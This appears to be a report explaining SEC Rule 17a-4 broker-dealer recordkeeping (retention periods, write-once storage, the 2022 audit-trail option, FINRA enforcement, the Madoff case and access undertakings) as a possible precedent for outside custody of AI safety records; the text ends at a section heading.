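# SEC Rule 17a-4 as a Precedent for Third-Party Custody of AI Safety Records

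## What records must a US broker-dealer keep, and who may inspect them?

SEC Rule 17a-4 is a US federal regulation that sets how long broker-dealers must keep their records, in what form, and on what terms regulators can get access to them. Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves and register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets. The comparison with AI companies rests on the fact that in both cases outsiders have to judge a firm by records that the firm itself makes. A broker-dealer that cheats a customer also writes the ledger that would show it, just as an AI company that finds a dangerous ability in its model also writes the test report.

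An AI safety record is a document or log showing what a developer tested, found, decided or did about a model's risks. Examples include the results of a test for help with making weapons and the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved a release. The most relevant companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models (statutes set their own thresholds). The law has only recently required them to keep any safety records, whereas broker-dealers have had detailed recordkeeping duties for decades.

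### Two rules, one for making records and one for keeping them

Section 17(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC require broker-dealers to make and keep, for set periods, records it prescribes as necessary or appropriate in the public interest, for the protection of investors, or to further the Act's other purposes (SEC, 2022). Congress left the list of records to the SEC, so the agency can change it by rulemaking, without a new statute.

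SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form the firm must keep them. Rule 17a-4 also covers documents that no rule requires the firm to create, such as bank statements and incoming letters, which the firm must keep once it has them. A required record is therefore any record that a rule requires the firm to make or keep.

Rule 17a-4 governs how firms keep records, and on its own it would mostly preserve whatever a firm chose to write down. In 2019 the SEC extended it to records about managing the risks of security-based swaps (derivatives tied to a single security or a narrow group of them). The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), a notice estimating the rule's paperwork burden, notes that separate rules, not Rule 17a-4, require firms to create those records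 and do the work behind them. An AI developer subject to a copy of Rule 17a-4, but not of Rule 17a-3, which requires firms to make records, could fully comply while doing little testing and recording even less.

### How long a firm must keep them

The main periods, from the rule text in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), are these:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Core ledgers, such as the daily record of trades and each customer's account ledger | Six years, the first two in an easily accessible place |
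| Communications relating to the firm's "business as such"; order tickets; bank statements; written agreements; internal audit working papers | Three years, the first two in an easily accessible place |
| Records of the terms on which a customer opened and held an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance and procedures manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that review customer accounts for unusual activity | Eighteen months, unless the firm can produce them promptly on request |
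| Charter, minute books and registration forms | The life of the firm and of any successor |

Some of these retention periods start when a record is created, and others start only when something ends. For example, a firm that uses a procedures manual for ten years must keep it for thirteen, because the three-year period starts when the firm stops using it. Rules for AI safety records would also have to specify when each period starts, since a test result presumably matters for as long as people use the model. A broker-dealer that gives up its registration must still keep its old records for the rest of each period.

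A few entries on the list somewhat resemble safety records. Besides the manuals and audit papers, a firm must keep, for three years, written documentation of any unauthorized access to customer information that it detects and of its response. But most of the list is bookkeeping that shows who owned what, who owed what, and who ordered which trade.

The requirement to keep communications has the least clear scope. A firm must keep the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all those it sends, including internal memoranda, if they relate to its "business as such". That phrase has been in the rule since 1961, and the SEC has never defined it, as the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes. The closest guidance is a remark in a 2001 SEC release that the content and audience of a message, whether paper or electronic, determine whether the firm must keep a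 copy. So if an email to a customer is a required record, the same words in a text message should be too. The rule presumably covers a note asking whether a customer's order can wait but not an invitation to lunch, and many messages are harder to classify.

In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker Dealers*, SIFMA, the industry's trade association, asks the SEC to specify which types of communication a firm must keep and to add safe harbors, conditions under which a firm can be sure it complies. The SEC's July 2026 agenda includes a proposal to clarify the phrase "business as such", expected in October 2026, though the law firm Proskauer warns in *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) that most practitioners attach little meaning to such dates. Sidley interprets the proposal's "deregulatory" label as a sign that the SEC intends to narrow the record-keeping duty.

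Rule 17a-4 does not cover most spoken communication. It expressly counts recordings of telephone calls as communications where a separate provision on swap dealers requires firms to keep them, and according to the SEC, eight broker-dealers are now in that position. The rule does not require other broker-dealers to record calls.

### The size of the system

Eight is a tiny share of the roughly 3,298 active, registered broker-dealers counted in the same SEC notice, down from 3,508 in the agency's previous estimate. (A separate SEC notice on Rule 17a-3 lists 3,342 registered firms at the end of 2024, so the decline looks steady.) SEC staff estimate that the average firm spends 254 hours a year preserving records under Rule 17a-4, and about $5,000 on storage. Firms with retail customers spend far more, and preserving their customers' account information takes up over four-fifths of the roughly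 4.8 million hours a year that the SEC attributes to the rule. Making the records takes even more time, about 9.8 million hours under Rule 17a-3 by the SEC's estimate.

These figures are estimates made for a paperwork statute, and little more than their order of magnitude is reliable. In its 2025 notice, the SEC calculates the cost of labour using almost 10 million hours, more than double the total it had just derived.

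Thousands of broker-dealers are in much the same business, so the SEC can name a particular ledger and expect every firm to have one. But there are few frontier developers, and their tests change from one model to the next, so a list of required safety records would probably be harder to write and go out of date faster.

### Who may inspect

The SEC shares the work of inspection with other bodies. Each broker-dealer has a designated examining authority, which examines whether the firm complies with the securities laws. The SEC notes that for most firms this is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms under the SEC's oversight, which US law calls a self-regulatory organization. State securities regulators may also request electronic records from firms under their jurisdiction.

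In 2022 the SEC gave the examining authorities the same access it has under two paragraphs of the rule, one on electronic records and one on records that outsiders hold. It reasoned that these bodies need the same access because they conduct the examinations. The rule opens a firm's records only to its supervisors, so customers and the public have no right to inspect them. This limit may make the rule easier to transfer to AI developers, whose test results can contain trade secrets or dangerous detail.

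Paragraph (j) requires a firm to promptly give SEC representatives "legible, true, complete, and current copies" of the records it must preserve. It also covers any other records subject to examination under Section 17(b) of the Act, so a firm can't withhold a document just because no rule required the firm to keep it. Paragraph (j) does not require the SEC to suspect wrongdoing before requesting records.

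The rule doesn't say how fast "promptly" is. The one related figure in the interpretations FINRA prints beneath the rule comes from a 1983 SEC letter, which lets a branch office hold its own records if the firm agrees to get them to its main office within 36 hours of a regulator's request. The rule's wording is stricter for electronic records, since the firm must be ready at all times to provide any stored record immediately. The firm must also provide records in a reasonably usable electronic format if the SEC's representative asks for one. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide for small firms, explains this as a format compatible with commonly used systems for reading electronic records, so a file that only the firm's own software can open doesn't satisfy the request.

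### One email through capture, preservation, custody and access

Keeping records involves four functions: capture (getting a record into the system), preservation (keeping it unaltered), custody (physically holding it), and access (being able to produce it). A firm can do one of these well while failing at another.

Suppose a customer emails her broker, asking him to sell 200 of her shares and confirm the commission. If the firm's mail server copies every incoming message into an archive, the email is saved within seconds and the broker cannot prevent it. Rule 17a-3 also requires the firm to write an order ticket and enter the trade in its daily record. The firm must keep the email and the ticket for three years and the daily record entry for six. If she had sent the same message to the broker's personal phone, the firm would have had the same duty to keep it, but nothing would have copied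 it into the archive.

Rule 17a-4 has little on how records get into the archive. An electronic system must automatically verify the completeness and accuracy of its processes for storing and retaining records. That should catch a message that goes missing inside the archive, but probably not one that never arrived.

The firm must keep the email until at least 2 March 2029, and in an easily accessible place until 2 March 2028. Throughout that time, it must protect the email from undetected changes. If the broker sold 2,000 shares by mistake, for example, he might want to add a zero to the customer's message to make the error look like hers. The firm can use write-once storage, in which nobody can alter or erase a record, or, since 2022, an editable system that logs every change and can re-create the original.

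The rule lets the firm keep the email on its own servers or on a cloud company's. An outside company that holds the records must file a written promise with the SEC about regulators' access to them. The broker-dealer still owns the records and remains responsible for them, whatever its contract with that company says. The SEC has never used Rule 17a-4 to require a firm to store its records with a third party.

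Broker-dealers also report their orders and trades outside the firm, to a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the exchanges and FINRA operate jointly. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. Under the proposal, firms would still have to keep their own records of what they report for at least three years. For custody alone, this database is a closer precedent than Rule 17a-4 for having an outside party hold AI safety records. But it collects standardised trade data, not the emails and memos in which people explain what they were doing. It has also been expensive, with operating costs that the SEC's chairman put at "nearly $250 million a year" before recent cuts.

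A firm needs access to its records when, for example, a FINRA examiner asks in 2027 for every message between a broker and his customers in March 2026. The firm has to find those messages among perhaps millions of others, which is why the rule also requires it to keep the information needed to locate each record. Then it has to download a copy that a person can read. A company can store the records without having this access. Cloud companies told the SEC that they could not give the traditional promise to hand over broker-dealers' records, because the broker-dealer controlled the recordkeeping system and the access to it.

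The examiner can compare a customer's email with the order ticket and the daily record of trades. If she doubts all three, she can ask the customer, who probably still has the sent message. An internal memo has no such copy outside the firm, and most AI safety records would be internal documents.

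## How did write-once storage work, and what could it prove?

From 1997 until the SEC added the audit-trail alternative in 2022, a broker-dealer that kept required records electronically had to keep them in write-once storage. Rule 17a-4 had no provision for electronic storage before 1997. Firms used paper or microfilm, and from 1993 SEC staff also let them use optical disks while the agency worked on an amendment. On a typical write-once disk, a laser recorded data by permanently burning a pattern into a metal film, so nobody could rewrite the record.

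The SEC's first draft covered only optical disks. The agency received 13 comment letters, and some of the writers asked it to allow optical tape and other media too. In its final rule, the SEC (1997) allowed any digital medium or system that kept records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". Because the rule named no specific technology, the requirement could later move from disks to software without a change of wording, and FINRA's *Records to Be Preserved by Certain Exchange Members, Brokers and Dealers* (2014) still reproduces the 1997 conditions.

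### The 1997 conditions

A person who cannot change a disk may still be able to replace it. If a firm burns a day's order tickets onto a disk and later wants to remove one, an employee could copy the other tickets onto a new disk, which would be just as unalterable, and throw the first one away.

Several of the rule's other conditions made such a swap harder. The firm had to put serial numbers on its original and duplicate disks, and a time and date on the information they held. The SEC later explained that the numbers distinguish one disk from another and tie each record to a particular disk, so a missing disk should leave a gap in the sequence. The firm also had to store a duplicate of every record separately from the original, on any medium the rule accepted, including microfilm. It had to index both copies and duplicate the index.

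Firms also needed an audit system, a log of what went into storage. The SEC did not specify its exact contents but expected it to show who entered each record, who made any change, and which documents were new or changed. Firms did not have to log people who only read a record. The storage system also had to automatically verify the quality and accuracy of the recording process. That check could catch a badly burned disk but not a false order ticket recorded accurately.

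The employee would therefore have to forge a serial number, replace the duplicate and doctor the log to get rid of the unwanted ticket. One person would struggle to do all that unnoticed, but a firm's management could order it because the firm controlled all these safeguards. Before using electronic storage, a firm had to notify its examining authority (90 days ahead for anything other than optical disks) and supply a statement, which it could write itself, that the storage met the conditions.

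The rule let firms keep the disks themselves but leave the means of reading them with an outsider. A firm had to either keep the information needed to open its files ready for regulators or put the file formats and source code in escrow, where a third party would hold them for use if needed. The SEC wanted regulators to be able to read the disks even if the firm had closed or refused to cooperate.

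The SEC also worried that scanning could hide changes to a paper document. An erasure or a change of ink may be visible on a paper order ticket but not in a scanned image of it, so the staff's 1993 permission excluded order tickets. The SEC dropped the exclusion in 1997, saying that its experience with handwritten records on microfilm, allowed since 1970, had generally been positive and that many large firms no longer wrote tickets by hand. Its staff still wanted paper for a few documents that customers had to sign by hand before buying penny stocks, which are low-priced and often risky shares.

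### From disks to software

By 2003 firms and storage vendors were asking whether they could use ordinary magnetic disks, which are normally rewritable, if the system's built-in codes prevented rewriting. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed this if the system used "integrated hardware and software control codes" to stop anyone from overwriting, erasing or altering a record during its retention period. The vendors had described codes that nobody could turn off. The SEC cited recent cases of broker-dealers caught deleting emails as proof that records needed protection.

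The SEC refused to accept systems that only reduce the risk of alteration. A password limits who can change a record, but anyone who has the password can still change it. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a record's contents, reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. If a broker changes "200 shares" to "2,000 shares" in a stored email, the fingerprint will no longer match, so the firm will learn that someone altered the email, but the original wording will be gone.

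In 2019 the SEC went further and accepted software alone, as long as it prevents alteration throughout the retention period. The SEC confirmed in 2022 that firms using write-once storage can still rely on both interpretations.

The usual mechanism is a retention lock. When the customer's email from March 2026 enters the archive, the system stores it with an expiry date of 2 March 2029. If the broker persuades an administrator to try to delete it in 2027, the system checks the expiry date against its clock and rejects the command. It also rejects any attempt to overwrite the email, though the administrator could store a doctored version as a separate record alongside the original. A well-designed lock also prevents him from changing the expiry date to an earlier one. After 2 March 2029, the firm may delete the email and reuse the space.

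But the firm must be able to extend the period. If it receives a subpoena for the email in February 2029, it has to keep the email for as long as the legal duty lasts, even after Rule 17a-4 no longer requires it. The SEC also advised firms to set their systems to keep records permanently by default, so that a record isn't lost because an employee forgot to enter an expiry date.

Whether anyone can override a lock depends on the product and its settings. Amazon's user guide describes two modes for S3 Object Lock, a feature of its cloud storage. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a locked record early. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the record early or shorten its retention period, including the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. The only way to remove the record early is to close the account. Governance mode on its own would presumably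 fail the SEC's 2003 test, because it restricts who can delete a record but doesn't prevent deletion.

A burned disk was permanent because of its material, but with a software lock, a regulator has to trust the code, the clock and the security of the machines it runs on. If an administrator could set the clock ahead to 2030, the customer's email would look expired. The weakness that showed up in practice is that the firm still decides which records go into locked storage and for how long. That discretion is why the SEC wanted senior managers to approve the configuration.

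### The twelve settlements of 2016

In December 2016 FINRA fined twelve firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep electronic records in write-once format. The fines ranged from $500,000 for PNC Capital Markets to $4 million shared by two Wells Fargo companies (InvestmentNews, *Finra slaps 12 firms with $14.4 million fine for cybersecurity issues*, 2017). The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings.

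The number of records is less certain. According to FINRA's announcement, the failures affected millions of records at each firm and hundreds of millions at some. FINRA gave no overall count, and Reuters' *FINRA fines Wells Fargo, others $14 mln for records' changeable format* (2016) reported only "hundreds of millions" of documents across the group. Even "millions" at each firm seems a little too high. FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* (2021), a settlement with two Wells Fargo brokerage firms, states that the 2016 case against them and a sister firm involved approximately one million records.

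Those Wells Fargo failures lasted from 2003 until the firms signed the 2016 settlement. FINRA said only that most of the failures across the twelve firms had lasted for "prolonged periods".

FINRA had listed the storage rule as a possible examination topic for 2016. It then carried out such examinations and brought the twelve cases, according to JD Supra's *FINRA Is Ready to Lace-up and Focus on "Blocking and Tackling"*. But some of the firms told InvestmentNews that they had found the problem first. Wells Fargo said it had reported itself, SunTrust Robinson Humphrey said it had identified the matter on its own, and Georgeson Securities said it was already fixing its storage when FINRA's examination began. These companies had just paid fines, so their accounts deserve some caution. If they are right, several of the firms noticed the failure before examiners did, even where it had gone on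 for years.

FINRA did not mention any altered records in its announcement, and PNC's spokesman said the firm had found no evidence that anyone had modified or lost records. A firm that kept its records in rewritable storage for years can't offer much stronger assurance than that. FINRA also found that three of the twelve firms had failed to keep some required records at all, and the Wells Fargo brokerage firms had lost at least 150,000 communications.

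FINRA presented the cases as part of its work on cybersecurity, arguing that hackers threatened poorly protected records. Write-once storage would stop an intruder from changing a customer's account history, but not from reading it.

The firms also had to review their procedures and send FINRA a plan within 60 days (Burns, Gray and Hanniford, 2016, *FINRA Penalizes Firms $14.4 Million for Cybersecurity Deficiencies*). Within 180 days, each firm's chief compliance officer had to certify that the firm had put the approved procedures in place.

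At Wells Fargo, the certificate was poor evidence of compliance. In November 2016, shortly before the settlement, staff discovered another system that did not use write-once storage. It held records of the firms' customer identity checks, which help guard against money laundering. An internal working group decided to refer the problem to the people who handled reports to FINRA, but it never reached them. In June 2017 the firms certified that they had adopted procedures reasonably designed to comply. They went on using the faulty system, rediscovered the problem in January 2020, reported it that April and moved the records by August.

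By then about 13 million records, concerning some 8.2 million customers, had been on the wrong system at some point since 2003. The firms had added around 4 million of them after their staff first discovered the failure. The system also lacked the required log of entries, and the firms had never given FINRA the 90 days' notice. FINRA fined them a further $2.25 million. It had held the firms' certificate since June 2017 but learned of the failure only when the firms reported it, more than three years after the first discovery.

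Other firms made similar mistakes. FINRA's *September 2017 Disciplinary Actions* (2017) lists a fine for Acorns Securities over about 10 million records, and FINRA's *December 2017 Disciplinary Actions* (2017) lists one for BOK Financial Securities over some 730,000 order tickets. Most of these cases probably reflect carelessness more than concealment. A large firm has many systems, and someone has to connect each of them to the locked archive.

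### An unaltered record can still be false

An intact write-once copy proves that nobody has changed the record since it entered storage. If the entry date is reliable, the copy also proves that the record existed by that date. When SEC staff suspect that a firm has altered a record, they ask for the write-once copy to compare with the version on the firm's working systems. If a broker claims that his customer ordered 2,000 shares, an archived email ordering 200 is evidence against him.

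A write-once copy doesn't prove that the record was true when someone wrote it, or that the archive is complete, since the system can't preserve a message it never received. Write-once storage also can't force anyone to make a record on time. If a manager writes up a January meeting in June, the system preserves the June document, although the entry date may reveal the delay.

Bernard Madoff's fraud shows how much this matters. Madoff ran a registered broker-dealer in New York and told his investment clients that he was trading large amounts of stock for them. The trades were fictitious, and he used other clients' deposits to pay withdrawals. His staff used past prices to invent the trades after the fact and produced matching account statements and trade records. The scheme collapsed in December 2008.

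*Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), a report by the SEC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that SEC staff had conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's business without ever verifying his trading through an independent party. The obvious choice was the Depository Trust Company, which holds most US shares and records how many belong to each member firm. If Madoff had bought the shares, they would have appeared in his firm's account there.

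In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the depository. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected them to call the depository and end the scheme, and was astonished when they didn't follow up. An SEC lawyer testified that after the collapse, it took a few days and a phone call to the depository to confirm that Madoff had not made the trades.

Write-once storage would have preserved Madoff's false statements unaltered. An examiner who compared the archived copies with the ones clients had received would have found that they matched, and might have been reassured. The entry dates could have helped, because Madoff picked his trades in hindsight. A purchase dated 3 March but first stored on 28 March would have looked suspicious to anyone who checked. With a reliable clock and a duty to store each trade on the day, he could still have invented trades, but he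 would have had to choose them before he knew how prices would move.

Write-once storage also makes a false record harder to withdraw. Once the depository had reported that the shares weren't there, Madoff could not have replaced the archived statements with more modest ones. The outside record exposes the false entry, and write-once storage stops the firm from revising it afterwards.

An AI developer could put a test report in write-once storage on the day it was written, and a later reader could be sure that nobody had changed it since. To check whether the test took place as described, the reader would need something like the depository's records. If the developer rented its computers, the cloud company's usage logs might show that a run of about the right size took place that week, but probably not what the model did in it.

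## Why did the SEC accept an audit trail in place of write-once storage in 2022?

By 2017 some broker-dealers were storing their required records twice, once in the systems their staff used and again in a write-once archive kept only to comply with Rule 17a-4. Five trade associations asked the SEC to end this duplication. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Exchange Act Rule 17a-4(f)* (2017) calls the archives "costly, outmoded, and inefficient storage containers".

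In October 2022 the SEC (2022) announced that firms could either stay with write-once storage or use an editable system with an audit trail.

### The copy that examiners rarely asked for

The associations' main complaint was about data that keeps changing. An email doesn't change after it is sent, and they accepted that firms routinely kept emails in write-once storage. But a database of trades or customer accounts changes all day, so a firm has to turn it into a static report before storing it this way. An addendum, SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Exchange Act Rule 17a-4(f)* (2018), describes databases that change several times a second and argues that a static copy of one has "next to no value".

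That goes too far, at least for the daily record of trades. Rule 17a-3 requires one itemised record per day, and an unalterable copy made at the close of business could be that record. The complaint about searching is stronger. Fidelity told the SEC that write-once records were hard to search, and American Funds Distributors said it had to move many of its records into a write-once system that was harder to use than the one it used to run its business.

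According to the associations, SEC and FINRA staff usually asked for customised extracts from the live systems where the firm had created the data. The SEC confirmed that its staff did not typically ask for write-once copies unless they suspected that records had been altered.

The associations took this as evidence that the archive was of little use. But an archive that examiners open only in suspicious cases can still be worth having, because the live record is least reliable in those cases. Knowing about the locked copy may also deter brokers from doctoring the live one.

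The weakness is that an examiner has to suspect tampering before she asks for the originals. If she takes every order ticket from the live system and the doctored ones look plausible, she will never ask. She could avoid this problem by comparing a random sample of records across both systems.

The associations also complained of unequal treatment. In 2001 the SEC had decided not to require write-once storage for investment advisers and investment companies, saying that it had not had significant problems with them altering stored records. By 2017, according to the petition, broker-dealers were the only regulated financial firms in the US that still had to use it. The associations pointed out that the SEC had never shown that advisers altered fewer records than broker-dealers did. That is a fair point, although when the SEC defended the requirement in 2003, it had recent cases of broker-dealers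 deleting emails.

The Wells Fargo case suggests another argument for a single system. If the system a firm works in also meets the rule, the firm doesn't have to remember to connect it to a separate archive, though it still has to make sure the system logs changes properly.

### What the audit trail must contain

FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments*, a chart that compares the old rule with the new one, lists four things that the time-stamped trail must include:

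1. All modifications to and deletions of the record, or of any part of it.
2. The date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record.
3. The identity of the individual who did so, if applicable.
4. Any other information needed to keep the record secure and authentic, and to re-create the original.

The SEC added "if applicable" to the requirement that the audit trail identify who changed a record, after a commenter pointed out that an automated process often makes the change. The same commenter noted that many systems log a user number instead of a name, and the SEC accepts a number that identifies the person. When software makes the change, the trail needs the date and time but no individual. AI developers might often fall under this exception, because software agents may write or edit many of their records. A rule for them would probably need to require that the log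 show which agent acted and on whose instructions.

The SEC's draft would also have required firms to be able to re-create "interim iterations" of a record, the versions between the original and the latest one. SIFMA objected that a system might not be able to reproduce every version of a record that had changed many times. RegEd, a compliance software vendor, asked when the audit trail had to begin, and gave the example of a draft blotter (a daily record of trades) that never becomes an official record of the firm.

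The SEC used the blotter, a firm's daily record of trades, in its answer. If a firm makes 5,000 trades in a day, its system may update the running list 5,000 times, but Rule 17a-3 does not require the firm to keep those versions, only the itemised record of the whole day's trades. The audit trail applies to that daily record and must show if someone later deletes a trade from it. The SEC dropped the phrase "interim iterations" to make clear that the trail covers final required records and not drafts.

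This leaves a small gap for intermediate versions of a record. If someone changes a final record on day 40 and again on day 60, the trail must list both changes and the firm must be able to re-create the original. The rule does not expressly require the firm to re-create the version from day 50, although a complete list of changes should normally make that possible.

Leaving out drafts would matter more for AI safety records than it does for blotters. A running list of trades contains little that the daily record lacks, but the first draft of a test report may contain a warning that a manager later removes. A rule for AI developers copied from this one would protect the final report but not the draft, unless it named drafts as required records. A broker-dealer may still have to keep a draft that one employee emails to another, because it would be an internal communication about the firm's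 business.

### Where the cost estimates came from

The SEC expected an audit-trail system to cost a large firm a tenth as much as write-once storage.

| System | Cost to build | Cost to run per year | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once, large firm | $10 million | $1.2 million | Estimate by SIFMA's members in 2017, which the SEC adopted |
| Write-once, surveyed firms | Over $6 million | Nearly $4 million | Averages from SIFMA's survey of April 2018 |
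| Audit trail, large firm | $1 million | $120,000 | SEC estimate, 2022 |
| Audit trail, small firm | $100,000 | $12,000 | SEC estimate, 2022 |

The cost figures for write-once storage come from firms that wanted the SEC to abolish the requirement. The SEC's 2022 release attributes the $10 million figure to the 2018 addendum, but it is in the original petition. The addendum reports an anonymous survey of 25 respondents, 16 of which had installed a new write-once system in the previous three years. Those systems cost less to build than the SEC had assumed, but about three times as much to run. Costs varied widely, and one firm had paid $39 million. All of these figures predate the SEC's 2019 decision to accept software locks on their own, which may have made write-once storage cheaper.

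The audit-trail figures have even weaker support. The SEC based them on industry feedback that the new systems would cost substantially less, and it cites the 2017 petition, which doesn't estimate the cost of an audit-trail system. The ratio of exactly ten to one for both building and running costs looks like a rule of thumb.

The SEC's category of large firms is also broad. It includes every broker-dealer with at least $10 million in assets. There were 854 such firms at the end of 2021, and 532 of them had less than $100 million. A $10 million archive would have cost as much as the total assets of the smallest firms in the category.

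The estimate is probably right that firms would save money, but the size of the saving is close to a guess. Many firms already had business systems that logged changes, and configuring one of those should cost less than building and maintaining a separate archive.

### A testable outcome or a general principle

The associations had asked for a looser requirement than an audit trail. Their proposed text would have required a firm to have "appropriate systems and controls" to ensure that its records were authentic and reliable. They took this standard from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and most swaps. The agency had required write-once storage since 1999, to match the SEC's rule, but the CFTC (2017) replaced that requirement with a general standard that let firms choose the technology.

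The SEC refused to adopt a general standard that required only appropriate systems and controls. It argued that an audit-trail requirement, like write-once storage, sets a "specific and testable outcome". An examiner can pick a record that someone has changed and check whether the firm can produce the original. Under the general standard, the examiner would have to judge whether the firm designed its system well. The SEC also doubted that the general standard would add anything, because broker-dealers already have a duty to preserve and produce required records, and so already need systems good enough to keep those records from being overwritten or lost.

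The Financial Services Institute, one of the five associations behind the petition, objected that the audit trail was not "technology-neutral" because the SEC was prescribing particular technology and formats, which would make it harder for firms to adopt later inventions. The SEC answered that the rule states what the system must achieve and lets the firm decide how to configure it. It conceded that different rules could cause inefficiency for firms registered with both the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. About 40 broker-dealers were probably registered with both because they were also futures commission merchants, which handle customers' futures trades.

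The SEC is right that its rule is easier to test than the CFTC's, but the two are more similar than the SEC implies. The CFTC's definition of a required record includes any record of a correction and, for electronic records, all stored data on how and when someone created or modified them. The CFTC told firms that they still had to maintain "a comprehensive audit trail". Like the SEC, it excluded drafts.

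Unlike the SEC's rule, the CFTC's text does not expressly require a firm to be able to re-create the original or to keep a record of who made a change. The CFTC's proposal had covered data on "by whom" a record was modified, where relevant, but the final definition covers only how and when. The definition is also limited to data that a system actually produces, so on a literal reading, a firm whose system logs no changes has no log to keep, though the general duty to ensure authenticity would probably fill that gap.

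### An order ticket changed on day 40

Take the broker who sold 2,000 shares when his customer had asked him to sell 200. Suppose the order ticket correctly showed 200. On day 40 the customer complains, and the broker persuades a system administrator to change the ticket to 2,000. On day 90 an SEC examiner asks for the ticket.

If the firm uses a live system and a separate write-once archive, it copied the original ticket into the archive on day 1. The examiner would normally receive the live version, which says 2,000. If the complaint makes her suspicious and she asks for the archived copy, she will see 200 and know that someone altered the ticket. The two copies show that the change happened after day 1, but not exactly when or who made it. She needs a log from the live system, if it keeps one, to learn more. The archive also helps only if the firm copies records into it promptly. If the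 firm had not copied the ticket until day 60, it would have archived the false version.

With an audit trail, there may be only one ticket, which lists 2,000. The trail shows that a particular user changed the number from 200 at 3:12 p.m. on day 40. If the SEC asks, the firm must provide the ticket and its trail in a searchable format. For routine examinations, this is better than an archive nobody opens, because an examiner can request the trails for a whole month of tickets and pick out those changed after the day of the trade, without first suspecting this broker.

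But the administrator who changed the ticket may also control the log. He could delete the entry for day 40, or edit the ticket directly in the underlying database so that the system never creates an entry. On day 90 the examiner would then receive a ticket for 2,000 shares and a trail showing no changes. The firm would have broken the rule, which requires the trail to include every modification, but its own system would contain no sign of this. The SEC's testable outcome would not reveal the violation, because the examiner can request the original only for changes that appear in the log.

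She might still discover the change from the email in which the customer asked the broker to sell 200 shares. The firm must also have a backup system or an equivalent safeguard, and a backup from before day 40 would contain the original ticket. But if the backup copies every change as it happens, it will also show 2,000.

A write-once archive with a properly set lock would have stopped the administrator from altering the archived ticket. The SEC said it had designed the audit trail to give "the same level of protection", but the audit trail can do that only if the administrators can't alter the log. The four required elements don't cover who may control the log. The fourth arguably requires a firm to protect it, since an unprotected log does little to ensure that a record is authentic, but the rule sets no specific test for that protection.

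In 2018, SIFMA and its partners told the SEC that, in the systems they had in mind, neither users nor administrators could delete a document before its expiry date, and nobody could remove the data that recorded changes. If a system works this way, its log is itself a form of write-once storage. Otherwise, the audit trail protects records from ordinary staff but not from the people who run the system.

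A firm could reduce the risk fairly cheaply, because a log of changes is usually much smaller than the records it describes. It could send each entry straight to write-once storage that a different department controls, or give an outsider a digital fingerprint of the log every night. If the administrator deleted the day-40 entry on day 41, the log would no longer match the fingerprint from the night before. This would be a much lighter form of outside custody than handing over the records, because the outsider would not have to hold any customer data. The fingerprint would not restore the deleted entry or reveal an edit that was never logged. To catch an unlogged edit, the firm would need to deposit fingerprints of the tickets themselves.

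### How many firms have switched?

Broker-dealers have been able to use the audit-trail alternative since 2023, but it is uncertain how many have. In 2022 the SEC did not know how many firms were running two systems, so it could not say how many would benefit. It predicted that 20 of the larger firms and 80 of the smaller ones would build new audit-trail systems, and that no larger firm would build a new write-once archive. It estimated that the new audit-trail systems, with backups, would cost the industry about $35 million, plus $4.2 million a year to run.

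Three years later, the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), a document justifying the rule's paperwork burden, used the same 20 and 80. These forecasts were made before the audit-trail option existed, so they don't show how many firms have switched. They also leave out firms that adapted a system they already had. The SEC believes that most of the 802 larger firms now registered have systems that could meet the audit-trail requirement without being rebuilt. It expects most of the 2,496 smaller firms to keep using write-once storage, microfilm or paper.

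The 2022 amendments also made switching harder to track because firms no longer have to notify their examining authority before they start using an electronic system. The old requirement had produced roughly 433 notices a year.

Some firms may never switch completely from write-once storage to an audit trail. The SEC considered making the audit trail compulsory, but decided against it because the cost could burden small and medium-sized firms most. It also lets a firm use both methods, and suggested that write-once storage might still suit emails or older records already in the archive. A firm that adds its last trading ledger to a write-once archive in October 2026 will have to maintain that archive until October 2032, unless it moves the ledger to other storage that meets the rule.

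## Who can give regulators the records if the firm does not?

Normally an examiner asks a broker-dealer for its records and the firm downloads them. But a firm may go out of business, refuse to cooperate, or have no staff left who know how to use an old system. Rule 17a-4 covers these cases by requiring someone to sign an undertaking, a filed promise to give regulators specified access to the records.

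Two paragraphs of the rule require undertakings that are easily confused. Paragraph (f) requires someone to guarantee access to a firm's electronic records, wherever the firm keeps them. The signer is either a designated third party (an unaffiliated outsider with access to the firm's system) or, since 2022, a designated executive officer (a senior manager of the firm). Paragraph (i) applies only when an outside company holds the records, and it binds that company.

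A designated third party might store none of a firm's records, and a cloud company might store all of them without being able to read any. A firm that keeps its archive on its own servers needs only the paragraph (f) undertaking, but one that rents servers from a cloud company also needs the paragraph (i) undertaking.

| Who signs | Holds the records? | Main promise | Where the undertaking is filed |
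|---|---|---|---|
| Designated third party, paragraph (f) | Not necessarily | To download records if the firm fails to | Examining authority |
| Designated executive officer, paragraph (f) | No, the officer works for the firm | The same | Examining authority |
| Outside recordkeeper, paragraph (i), traditional | Yes | To let regulators examine the records and to give them hard copies | SEC |
| Cloud provider, paragraph (i), alternative | Yes, often without being able to read them | To help regulators get access and not to obstruct them | SEC |

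### What a designated third party promises

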